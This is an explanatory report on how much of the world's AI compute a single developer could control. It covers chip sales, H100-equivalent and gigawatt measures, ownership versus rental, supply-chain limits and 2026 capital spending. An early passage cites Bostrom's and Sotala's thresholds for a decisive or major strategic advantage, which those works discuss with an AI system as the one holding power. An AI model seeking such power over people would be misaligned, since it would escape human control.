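# How much of the world's AI compute one developer could control

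## What a share of the world's AI compute means

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that AI systems run on. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that by the end of 2025 chip companies had sold hardware with as much compute as 20 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip released in 2022. A small number of companies own most of this hardware, and a handful use large parts of it to build the most capable models. A company's share of AI compute is the fraction of the world's total that it controls.

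A developer's share of the world's AI compute matters because AI labour needs hardware. A system that writes software or handles an insurance claim occupies chips for as long as it works, and running twice as many copies takes roughly twice as many chips. Jason Li and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI argued in October 2026 that the current buildout could support more AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) than the United States has workers. If such systems come to do much of the work people are now paid to do, whoever controls most of the chips might control most of the world's AI work.

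Two developers with equal hardware get different amounts of work from it if one has a better model, or software that runs the same model with less compute. Effective compute accounts for this difference. It is compute multiplied by how efficiently the user's software turns it into useful work. A developer with 30% of the chips, and software twice as efficient as everyone else's, has 60 units of effective compute against the others' 70, or 46% of the total.

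A company's share of AI compute matters politically as well as economically, and how much would be too much depends a good deal on the threshold of power one has in mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages great enough to make complete world domination possible. His definition does not include a quantity of chips. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a stricter test, under which the holder must have effective countermeasures against every move its opponents could make. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, proposed a lower threshold, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to threaten a catastrophe that kills ten million people or more. Both later works discuss an AI system as the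 holder, but the same tests apply to a company that directs such systems.

### What the chips do, and for whom

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. To use it, a computer multiplies those numbers by others and adds the results, trillions of times. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip does many thousands. Engineers measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. An H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, a coarse format that is precise enough for much AI work.

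Developers use this capacity for training, research experiments and inference. Training adjusts a model's numbers using enormous amounts of text and other data until its outputs are good. In research experiments, developers do trial runs and generate data to learn which ideas are worth a full training run, and this work includes whole models that the company never releases. Inference is running the finished model, for customers or inside the company.

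Final training runs account for a fairly small part of what AI developers spend on compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on the final runs of models it released. For two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the fractions were about 12% and 23%. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the calculations performed than of the spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Much of the hardware can be used for final runs, experiments or inference, so a developer with a large fleet can shift capacity between serving customers and improving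 its models.

Several companies stand between a chip's design and a model running on it. The main designers whose sales Epoch AI tracks are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the United States, and Huawei and Cambricon in China. Most designers own no chip factory and rely on a chip maker, above all TSMC of Taiwan. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres but buy them from manufacturing partners. Cloud owners then buy chips, install them and rent them out. They include Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and newer specialists such as CoreWeave. The last role is the frontier developer, a company or division that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Google fills nearly every role. It designs chips, owns data centres, rents capacity to Anthropic and runs DeepMind, which competes with Anthropic.

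### Counting in H100s and counting in gigawatts

AI chips differ too much in computing power to compare by number alone, so the usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate of 1,979 trillion a second, then multiplying the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a ratio of about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion operations a second, counts as about two-thirds of an H100.

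Companies more often state their capacity in electrical power. Electricity limits how many chips a site can run, and a building's power supply stays roughly constant when its owners replace old chips with newer ones. A figure in megawatts may cover the chips alone, all the computing equipment (the "IT power") or the whole facility, including cooling. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of the chips inside it.

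OpenAI is the one frontier developer that has published its capacity over several years, and it did so in gigawatts: 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The conversion in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats this as most likely IT power and assumes that OpenAI's fleet mirrors what Nvidia was selling as the fleet grew. Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100 and its sibling, the H200) each draw about 1,453 watts, counting their part of the server and other equipment, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them and supplies 690 H100e. The newer GB200, of the Blackwell generation, draws 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, which comes to about 1,210 H100e per megawatt. With some three Hoppers to every two Blackwells, the average is about 945. Then

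1,900 MW × 945 H100e per MW ≈ 1.8 million H100e.

Epoch AI's full model also counts older A100 chips, which do less computation per watt, and lets the uncertain inputs vary. Its median is 1.74 million, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gives 1.64 million. This agreement is reassuring, but the same two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000 for the end of 2024, and both rely on assumptions about prices or chip mixes that OpenAI has not confirmed. The 1.7 million figure is a reasonable estimate, with a margin of about a quarter on either side.

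The exchange rate between gigawatts and H100e also drifts. Each generation of chips does more work per watt, and energy efficiency has improved by about 40% a year according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. OpenAI's fleet shows the effect:

| End of year | Disclosed power | Estimated compute | H100e per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | about 515,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | about 640,000 |
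| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 H100e | about 920,000 |

Power rose between nine and ten times over the two years, while compute rose seventeen times. A company's share of the world's AI gigawatts can therefore differ from its share of the world's H100e, depending on how new its chips are and who designed them. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had roughly 74% as much power as OpenAI but, on Epoch AI's median estimates, 68% as much compute. About half of Anthropic's power went to Trainium2 chips, which provide fewer H100e per megawatt than Nvidia's Blackwells.

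H100e is also an imperfect measure, because it is based on a peak rate that chips seldom reach. The H200 has the same peak rate as the H100, so it counts as one H100e. Yet *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, a reference table last checked in February 2026, lists the H200 with 141 gigabytes of fast memory against the H100's 80, and the H200 moves data in and out of that memory more than 40% faster. Memory speed matters a lot for inference, because a chip must fetch the model's numbers from memory to produce each new word, and a chip with slow memory spends much of its time waiting. Networking speed matters too, because the largest models are spread over many chips that must constantly exchange results. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index that takes memory and communication between chips into account.

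Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak performance that a job achieves. Epoch AI's cost estimates assume only 15% to 35% for the main stage of training. Its estimates of each developer's compute ignore utilisation and count every chip available to the developer, including idle ones. Shares in H100e therefore measure potential compute. They are useful for comparing companies with similar fleets, and somewhat less useful for comparing a fleet tuned for inference with one built for training.

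### Stock, flow and the wait in between

The stock of AI compute is everything installed at a given date, and the flow is what companies add over a period. The distinction matters because AI compute is growing very fast. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

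Suppose the world has 16 million H100e running and will have 48 million a year from now. A developer with a tenth of the stock holds 1.6 million. If it gets 30% of the 32 million added during the year, it gains 9.6 million and ends with 11.2 million, or 23% of the new total, more than doubling its share. A developer with a large share today will see that share shrink quickly unless its own stock grows as fast as the world's.

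Sales figures also include chips that are not yet running. Chip companies book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers, and the chips still have to reach a data centre and be installed. The time between a chip's sale and its running in a data centre is the deployment lag. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it said chips were installed "within weeks". New designs can lengthen the lag. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months.

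In a fast-growing market, even a short lag between a chip's sale and its first use makes a large difference to how much compute is running. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the lag was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e is 9% of the total sold, but 11% or 15% of the total running, depending on the lag. The 9% is too low because OpenAI's figure covers capacity already in use. No one has good data on the lag, and a single average also hides variation. If a third of chips go into service at once and the rest wait a year, assuming a one-year lag for all of them leaves out the chips sold in the past year that are already running.

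### Owning, renting and deciding

A company can "have" a chip by owning it, renting it, or deciding what it runs, and different companies may do these things for the same chip.

Ownership is the easiest to trace, through sales records and company accounts, though it is less clear where outside investors hold part of a data centre or lenders have a claim on it. Epoch AI counts a rented chip under the cloud company that rents it out in its ownership figures, and under the tenant in its estimates of use. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no chips by this measure, since they rent nearly all their hardware. In May 2026, for instance, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis with about 280,000 H100e, but SpaceX still owns the chips.

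Whoever rents a chip usually decides what it runs, but renting or owning a chip does not always determine who decides. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, and the chips it uses for this may equal as much as a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI probably cannot move those chips to research. Google DeepMind neither owns chips nor rents them on the market, and depends on how its parent company divides capacity between DeepMind, cloud customers and products such as search and advertising.

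For example, in a hypothetical world with 100 running chips, Company A is a cloud owner with its own AI lab. It owns 40 chips, leases 25 of them to other developers, and rents 10 from a smaller cloud. Company B is a developer that owns no chips and rents 30.

| | Owns | Rents from others | Decides what they run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Company B | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Company A owns 40% of the chips, rents 10%, and can put 25% to work, and each figure is a correct measure of its share. It owns far more chips than Company B but can put fewer to work. Adding the chips A owns to those it rents would give 50%, which is wrong for any purpose because it includes 25 chips that A has promised to someone else. The right to decide how chips are used is the relevant measure of who commands the world's AI work, though B's right lasts only as long as its leases.

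## How much AI compute the world has and how fast it grows

Chip companies seldom publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the world's total AI compute from chipmakers' revenue and the price of each chip. This gives the total of 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, and the lower totals for chips in operation start from the same count.

### Counting chips through company accounts

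Nvidia is the easiest company to count. By Epoch AI's tally it earned $102.3 billion from compute products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and $111.0 billion in the three quarters after that. It does not consistently split this revenue by chip, so the researchers divide it up using the company's remarks to investors, analysts' estimates and press reports. Dividing the revenue from each type of chip by an average price gives a number of chips, and multiplying by the chip's H100 ratio gives compute. For July to September 2025, Epoch AI's January 2026 database has these figures for Nvidia's main products:

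| Chip | Number sold | Average price | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 127,000 | $25,000 | 127,000 H100e |
| B200 | 347,000 | $37,000 | 877,000 H100e |
| B300 | 541,000 | $43,000 | 1,367,000 H100e |

The split of revenue between chip generations affects the estimate because newer chips give more compute for the money. At these prices, a billion dollars buys 40,000 H100s, or 27,000 B200s, which are equivalent to 68,000 H100s. If the researchers assign too much revenue to the older chip, their estimate of the world total will be too low.

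Google gets its TPU chips through Broadcom, and the count of them is based on Broadcom's revenue. Amazon's Trainium chips are the hardest to count. Large data centres full of them establish a minimum, but the evidence for anything above it is indirect. The January database put Amazon's fourth-quarter 2025 shipments at 388,000 H100e, while a later ranking, Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, put them at 221,000.

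Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a 90% interval that spans a factor of about two. Some of the errors in the individual estimates should cancel in the total, but an error that affects every chip, such as a wrong assumption about discounts for large buyers, would not. Omitting the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's, makes the total slightly too low, and including chips that owners have retired makes it slightly too high.

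The industry sold about 14 million H100e in 2025, more than twice the total for all earlier years. Quarterly sales add up to about 5.3 million H100e for 2024 and 9.7 million for the first three quarters of 2025. Voronoi puts the fourth quarter of 2025 at 4.5 million, of which Nvidia supplied 65.5% and Google about 22%.

### The three totals at the end of 2026

The 20 million figure is now almost a year old, which is a long time in this market. The 2.5-fold yearly growth in sales works out at roughly 26% a quarter. Starting from the 4.5 million H100e of late 2025, that rate implies sales of 5.7, 7.1, 9.0 and 11.3 million in the four quarters of 2026, some 33 million in all. The three totals then become:

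| | End of 2025 | End of 2026, projected |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | 20 million H100e | 53 million |
| Running, with a lag of one quarter | 16 million | 42 million |
| Running, with a lag of two quarters | 12 million | 33 million |

The right-hand column is an extrapolation, but three later pieces of evidence fit it. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data centre revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so 2.1 times the revenue should mean about 2.7 times the compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* put Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100e, twice the compute of the quarter before. That would be 22% of a quarterly total of 9 million H100e, the same share Google had in late 2025. In November, Epoch AI also found that world compute capacity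 had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

Google's chip supply may be growing faster than Nvidia's. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips rose 221% in a year to $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). That figure includes some networking equipment and chips for customers other than Google, so it doesn't measure TPU sales alone.

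The one-quarter lag now looks more realistic than the two-quarter lag. The large cloud companies took about a month to bring racks of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, into production, half as long as the previous generation took, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia may still book a sale weeks before the cloud company gets the machine. So the best total to measure a share of running compute against at the end of 2026 is about 42 million H100e, with the other two figures as bounds.

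A count of data centres could eventually provide a separate check on these totals. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites in September 2026, which Epoch estimated to hold 44% of the world's AI compute. That is too small a share to determine the size of the lag, since the other 56% could be in newer or older sites than those listed.

### A slower but still very fast growth rate

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that quarterly sales had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. The later figure of 2.5 covers only the period since 2024. The difference comes mostly from 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and Nvidia's H100 set off a surge and quarterly sales grew about 6-fold. The later figure is the better guide to the next two years, because the 2023 surge started from a tiny base and cannot be repeated.

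Growth may have slowed further since. Epoch AI found some signs of a slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull while customers waited for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales up to July 2026. In the next quarter, Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion and Nvidia's data centre revenue grew 21% from the quarter before. That supports the lull explanation, though a single quarter is weak evidence about a trend.

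When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of all the compute ever sold is less than a year old, so retiring old chips hardly affects the total. Today's ownership is also only a limited guide to next year's, because most of the compute that will exist next year has not yet shipped.

The growth rate also depends on the unit. According to Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when peak operations grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips have improved more in memory and networking than in raw arithmetic. A developer with unusually new hardware therefore has a larger share of the world's inference capacity than of its H100e. Demand still seems to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported an estimate that the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) the world could serve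 was growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand for them was growing about 10-fold.

### From a silicon wafer to a running machine

Making AI compute takes several steps, and the slowest one limits total output. A chip factory first prints the processors onto silicon discs called wafers. TSMC does this for most of the leading designers, using processes it calls N5 and N3. Memory makers, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, separately produce high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, by stacking 8 to 16 thin memory chips. Advanced packaging then joins the processors and the memory stacks on a shared base, with wiring dense enough to move data between them as fast as AI work needs. TSMC also does most of the packaging. Server builders mount the finished chips in racks, which go to a data centre that must already have power and cooling.

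Memory seems to be the tightest step in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 finding that memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in an August 2026 interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, that memory makers were raising prices very quickly and TSMC very slowly. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), repeated Dylan Patel's earlier estimate that one gigawatt of Rubin machines takes 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the kind of memory chip from which HBM is made. That is nearly three memory wafers for every processor wafer. These prices and quantities don't prove that TSMC has spare capacity, because it could be full and still choose to raise prices slowly.

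Nvidia has booked a large part of this supply years ahead. Its commitments to buy components and capacity from suppliers rose from $119 billion in the spring of 2026 to $279 billion in the summer and $390 billion in October. Nvidia attributed most of the last increase to multiyear memory contracts. Of the $390 billion, $69 billion is due by late January 2027 and $203 billion in the following fiscal year.

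For comparison, Nvidia's revenue and profit margin in the October quarter imply that it spent about $29 billion making its products, or $117 billion a year. It has already committed about 70% more than that for next year. Some of the increase will go to higher memory prices, so the commitments do not guarantee 70% more chips. But they do mean that even a buyer with a great deal of money in 2027 will find much of that year's output already promised.

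Nvidia's rivals are also claiming capacity at the same factories. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported in September 2026 that Broadcom had begun shipping Google's TPU 8i and OpenAI's first chip, and had arranged with two investment firms to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028.

### Romeo Dean's forecast, a year and a half later

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (April 2025) modelled this chain for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. It projected that the world's stock would grow about 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. This growth rate is the product of two others, a 1.35-fold yearly increase in computation per unit of silicon area and a 1.65-fold yearly increase in the silicon area made for AI chips.

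The first rate continues a historical trend. The second is based on packaging and HBM, the two steps Dean expected to limit production. Capacity for each had grown about 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024, but TSMC and SK Hynix planned to expand it only about 1.6-fold a year after that. Dean expected them to beat their plans and double capacity each year. He then divided by 1.2 because each new generation is harder to make, which gives about 1.65. He did not expect processor wafers to limit production before 2028. AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's N5 and N3 output in 2023, and he calculated that even with a yearly doubling they would use no more than about 40% by 2027.

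His rows for 2025 and 2026 can now be compared with the estimates above:

| | Dean's forecast | Estimate from sales |
|---|---|---|
| Made in 2025 | 11 million H100e | 14 million |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| Made in 2026 | 25 million | 33 million (projected) |
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 40 million | 53 million (projected) |

Dean's figure for the 2025 stock looks nearly right, but two errors offset each other. He started from 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, whereas Epoch AI's database adds up to 6.9 million, and he expected the stock to double during 2025, when it tripled. Some of the gap in the starting point may exist because the database leaves out chips from before 2022 and smaller designers' chips from before 2024.

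Dean's forecast for 2025 was too low, probably because the industry made more silicon than he expected. A B200 has 2.53 times the computing power of an H100 and two processors, each about the size of the H100's, so it is about 1.26 times as powerful for its area. That is close to the 1.22 Dean assumed for the average 2025 chip. If his efficiency figure was about right, packaging and memory must have grown by more than the factor of 1.65 in his model. This check is rough because Google's and Amazon's chips have different proportions.

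His figure of 100 million for the end of 2027 now looks somewhat low. Even if sales stayed at about 11 million H100e a quarter after the last quarter of 2026, the total sold would reach about 98 million by the end of 2027.

### Thirty, fifty, seventy gigawatts

Patel expected the world to add about 30 GW of AI capacity in 2026, 50 GW in 2027, roughly 70 GW in 2028 and 90 to 100 GW in 2029. He called 80 GW the upper bound for 2028.

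His 30 GW for 2026 fits the sales estimate. Thirty-three million H100e spread over 30 GW is 1.1 million per gigawatt, between the 920,000 of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 and the 1.21 million of a GB200 system. If the compute in each new gigawatt keeps improving by 40% a year, as energy efficiency has done, Patel's figures translate into H100e as follows:

| | Capacity added | Compute added | Total at year's end |
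|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 GW | 33 million H100e | 53 million H100e |
| 2027 | 50 GW | 77 million | 130 million |
| 2028 | 70 GW | 151 million | about 280 million |

On these figures, the amount of compute added each year grows 2.3-fold in 2027 and less than 2-fold in 2028, compared with 2.5-fold now. Even Patel's optimistic forecast therefore implies a slowdown, unless new chips improve faster than the old trend, which he thinks they might. He says the current generation delivers three to five times the performance per watt of the previous one, a much larger gain than peak operations alone would show.

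Patel's total is harder to reconcile with the chip counts. He agreed with his interviewer that the world would have over 200 GW by the end of 2028. The three yearly additions come to 150 GW, so about 50 GW would have to have been running at the start of 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that January that 15 million H100e need over 10 GW. At OpenAI's ratio of compute to power, the 20 million H100e sold by then would need about 22 GW. Patel may be counting whole facilities, or older hardware that Epoch AI leaves out. The difference matters for estimating a developer's share, because 50 GW would be 25% of a 200 GW world total but 29% of a 172 GW one.

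Above about 100 GW a year, the supply of machines that print the processors may become the limit. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that the most advanced processes use, and it depends on the German firm Carl Zeiss for their mirrors. Patel expected about 100 machines for 2030. He recalled that earlier in 2026 Zeiss had not thought it would need to make enough mirrors for even that many. Dean's model also put the wafer limit after 2027, when he expected the volume of AI chips to grow about 1.25-fold a year, down from 1.65-fold.

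### Why money raises supply slowly

Patel's interviewer doubted that a shortage of mirrors could last. He had a language model run Patel's figures on chip-factory equipment, and estimated that spending about $6 billion on a factory and its tools would add a gigawatt of AI capacity every year. Over five years, the first gigawatt would earn for five years, the second for four, and so on, for a total of 15 gigawatt-years. At his assumed $100 billion per gigawatt-year, that is $1.5 trillion. His $100 billion is well above what a gigawatt earns in a year today, and the total ignores the cost of the data centres, the power and the AI research. But even a tenth of that return would normally attract investment very quickly.

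Patel agreed that the money would eventually have this effect, but argued that it would take years. The developer that earns the money rents from a cloud owner, which buys from Nvidia, which orders from TSMC, which buys machines from ASML, which orders mirrors from Zeiss. Each supplier has to believe that demand will last long enough to pay for a new plant, because one that triples its capacity for a boom can be left with idle factories afterward. Patel thought that giving Zeiss $10 billion to expand would make a difference, but that someone would have to do the same for every company in the chain. He did not expect that to happen in 2026, 2027 or 2028.

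Patel also thought the developers could not yet afford the expansion. He expected their combined revenue in 2027 to be in the hundreds of billions of dollars, while spending on chips, factories, data centres and power would be about $2 trillion. Most of the money for expansion must therefore come from lenders and companies further down the supply chain. Nvidia's memory contracts are one way around this, because a supplier takes less risk in expanding when it has a guaranteed buyer for several years. If ASML and Zeiss got similar contracts, supply could grow faster than Patel expected.

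Some steps in adding compute take much longer than others. A cloud company can install a delivered rack in about a month. Packaging and HBM lines can expand substantially within a year, as they did in 2024. Processor capacity grows much more slowly, and Dean put the growth of TSMC's N5 and N3 lines at around 15% a year. Lithography is slower still, with suppliers already planning for 2030. Builders must start on data centres and power plants before the chips exist. Patel pointed out that if the world is to install 100 GW in one year and 150 GW in the next, the buildings for the 150 GW have to go up during the first year, and the turbines for the year after must be on order by then. Until the factories expand, a developer that suddenly has much more money can do little to increase the number of chips and can mostly just change who gets them.

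## Who owns the chips

Five American companies owned 71% of the 20 million H100e that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These were the five largest hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest data-centre fleets (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle). Their combined share had risen from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the total. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any one of Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta.

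With Epoch AI's separate estimates for CoreWeave and for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX, the world's compute divided roughly like this:

| Owner | Compute sold by the end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million H100e | 25% |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | 9.2 million | 46% |
| Chinese companies | just over 1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 850,000 | 4% |
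| xAI | 550,000 | 3% |
| Everyone else | about 3.4 million | 17% |

The last row is a remainder, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of it. Much of it probably belongs to the dozens of neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Many neoclouds are outside the United States and build with support from a national government.

Published totals for "the hyperscalers" differ partly because some counts leave out Oracle. Oracle bought an estimated 7–8% of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025, so leaving it out lowers the total by a few points.

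Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips informally and does not try to follow legal title. It counts all of Colossus 2, xAI's second large data centre, as xAI's, although outside investors own part of it. It assigns the chips at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, to Oracle because Oracle buys the computing equipment there. Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site.

### How a chip gets an owner

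Some chips are easy to assign to an owner. Epoch AI attributes all of Google's TPUs to Google, all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese companies as a group. Google's lead comes almost entirely from its TPUs, which make up nearly 4 million (90% interval 3.1 to 4.5 million) of its 5 million H100e.

Nvidia's chips are harder to trace to their owners, because Nvidia doesn't publish what each customer buys and often sells through firms that assemble servers. It does tell investors roughly how much of its data centre revenue comes from its largest customers, and for most of 2025 large cloud companies accounted for about 50%. Financial analysts estimate each company's share. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. That is about 21% of data centre revenue, since data centres brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024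 and Microsoft presumably bought few of its gaming chips.

The analysts' shares don't quite match Nvidia's statements. The analysts gave Microsoft, Amazon and Google about 37% of data centre revenue in 2024. Oracle probably had less than 8%, so the four fall short of the 50% that Nvidia reported for 2025. Epoch AI therefore raised its 2025 estimates for Amazon, Google and Oracle. It also raised Meta from 11% to about 13%, because Meta's total data centre spending had grown quickly. Its final figures for 2025 are 21% for Microsoft, 13% for Meta, about 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7–8% for Oracle.

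A share of revenue becomes a share of chips only after a correction for discounts. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than other buyers, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average dollar by a factor of

(1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*).

With *h* at about one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, the correction raises each hyperscaler's count by only 3% to 6%.

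CoreWeave's fleet is the best documented, because CoreWeave is a public company that does little besides rent out AI compute. It reported 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI converts the extra megawatts into chips much as it did for OpenAI's fleet, then adds chips waiting to be installed. It estimates a total of about 852,000 H100e, with a 90% interval only 55,000 wide. At typical rental prices, a fleet of that size would have earned $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave earned.

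### How far to trust the shares

The estimates for other owners are less precise. Epoch AI relies heavily on one research firm's count for Oracle's purchases before 2025, and it puts Meta's share of AMD's 2025 sales between 30% and 60%. The ranking of owners is somewhat more certain than the wide intervals suggest, because much of the uncertainty is about how many chips Nvidia sold in total. If that total is too high, the estimates for Microsoft and Meta are both too high, but Microsoft still ranks ahead of Meta.

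China's share has the largest known gap, because it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia hardware reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of American export controls. Official sales of Nvidia chips there since 2022 total about 400,000. Adding the smuggled chips would raise China's share from about 5% to between 6% and 13%, mostly by reducing the share of "everyone else". China's share also leaves out the advanced chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

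The hyperscalers' combined share may have stopped rising. Nvidia attributed slightly over 50% of its data centre revenue to all five of them in the quarter that ended in January 2026. Earlier in 2025, it had attributed about 50% to large cloud companies, a group that excludes Meta. Other buyers were growing faster by the January quarter, and the two largest of them, SpaceX and CoreWeave, kept growing. SpaceX's computing capacity reached 1.7 gigawatts in September 2026, up from 0.6 a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3*. CoreWeave (2026) reported growing from 590 megawatts to over 1.7 gigawatts in the same period. Both companies nearly tripled their power while the world's compute grew about 2.6-fold. Compute grows faster than power as chips improve, so both probably gained share.

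Frontier developers are also starting to buy chips. By March 2026 Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of TPUs directly from Broadcom, which planned to supply a gigawatt of them during the year. Epoch AI estimates that this is roughly 600,000 chips, or 10% to 20% of the year's TPU production. At 2.3 H100e each, Anthropic would own about 1.4 million H100e, some 4% of the compute the industry is likely to sell in 2026. Assigning every TPU to Google was reasonable for 2025 but would overstate Google's share for 2026.

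### What the owners are spending in 2026

Epoch AI's ownership series ends with 2025, so the best evidence for 2026 is capital expenditure (capex), spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, up from their combined guidance of about $640 billion in January.

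| Company | Latest quarter | Full-year plan |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Oracle | $28.5 billion (June to August) | $90–95 billion (year to May 2027) |
| SpaceX | $19.6 billion | $68–86 billion |
| CoreWeave | | $37–39 billion |

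Microsoft's quarterly figure is the $210 billion minus the other three figures. *How Will Oracle's Heavy AI Spending Shape the Stock's Cash Flow Trend?* (Sawalka, 2026) gives a lower figure of $39.4 billion for Microsoft's additions to property and equipment. The difference is probably finance leases, long leases that accounting rules treat as purchases.

Oracle plans to spend much more than the $55.7 billion it spent in the fiscal year to May 2026 (Stan 2026, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*). In October it said it expected spending to peak this fiscal year and next (CNA, *Oracle eases AI spending worries with plan to turn cash flow positive*).

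SpaceX's total for 2026 is uncertain. CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* reports that AI accounted for $16.4 billion of its third-quarter spending and that the company expected its capex to stay near the same level, which would make about $68 billion for the year. AktienCheck's *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) instead gives a company forecast of $35–40 billion for the fourth quarter alone, which would bring the year to about $86 billion. dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026) reports that CoreWeave raised the lower end of its range by $2 billion in November because it expects to install equipment sooner than planned.

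The seven plans add up to roughly $915–960 billion, although the fiscal years differ and the sum includes spending on warehouses and rockets. Amazon and Google both expect to spend considerably more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders alone could reach a combined $1 trillion that year.

### From dollars to chips

Meta is the simplest company on which to try the conversion from capex to compute, because it has no cloud business and buys mostly Nvidia chips. It spent $72 billion on capex in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia received about 30% of Meta's capex in 2024, and the fraction probably rose slightly in 2025. A rack of Blackwell chips, with its networking, typically costs a little under $50,000 per chip, and each chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so one H100e costs about $20,000. Then

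$72 billion × 30% ÷ $20,000 ≈ 1.1 million H100e.

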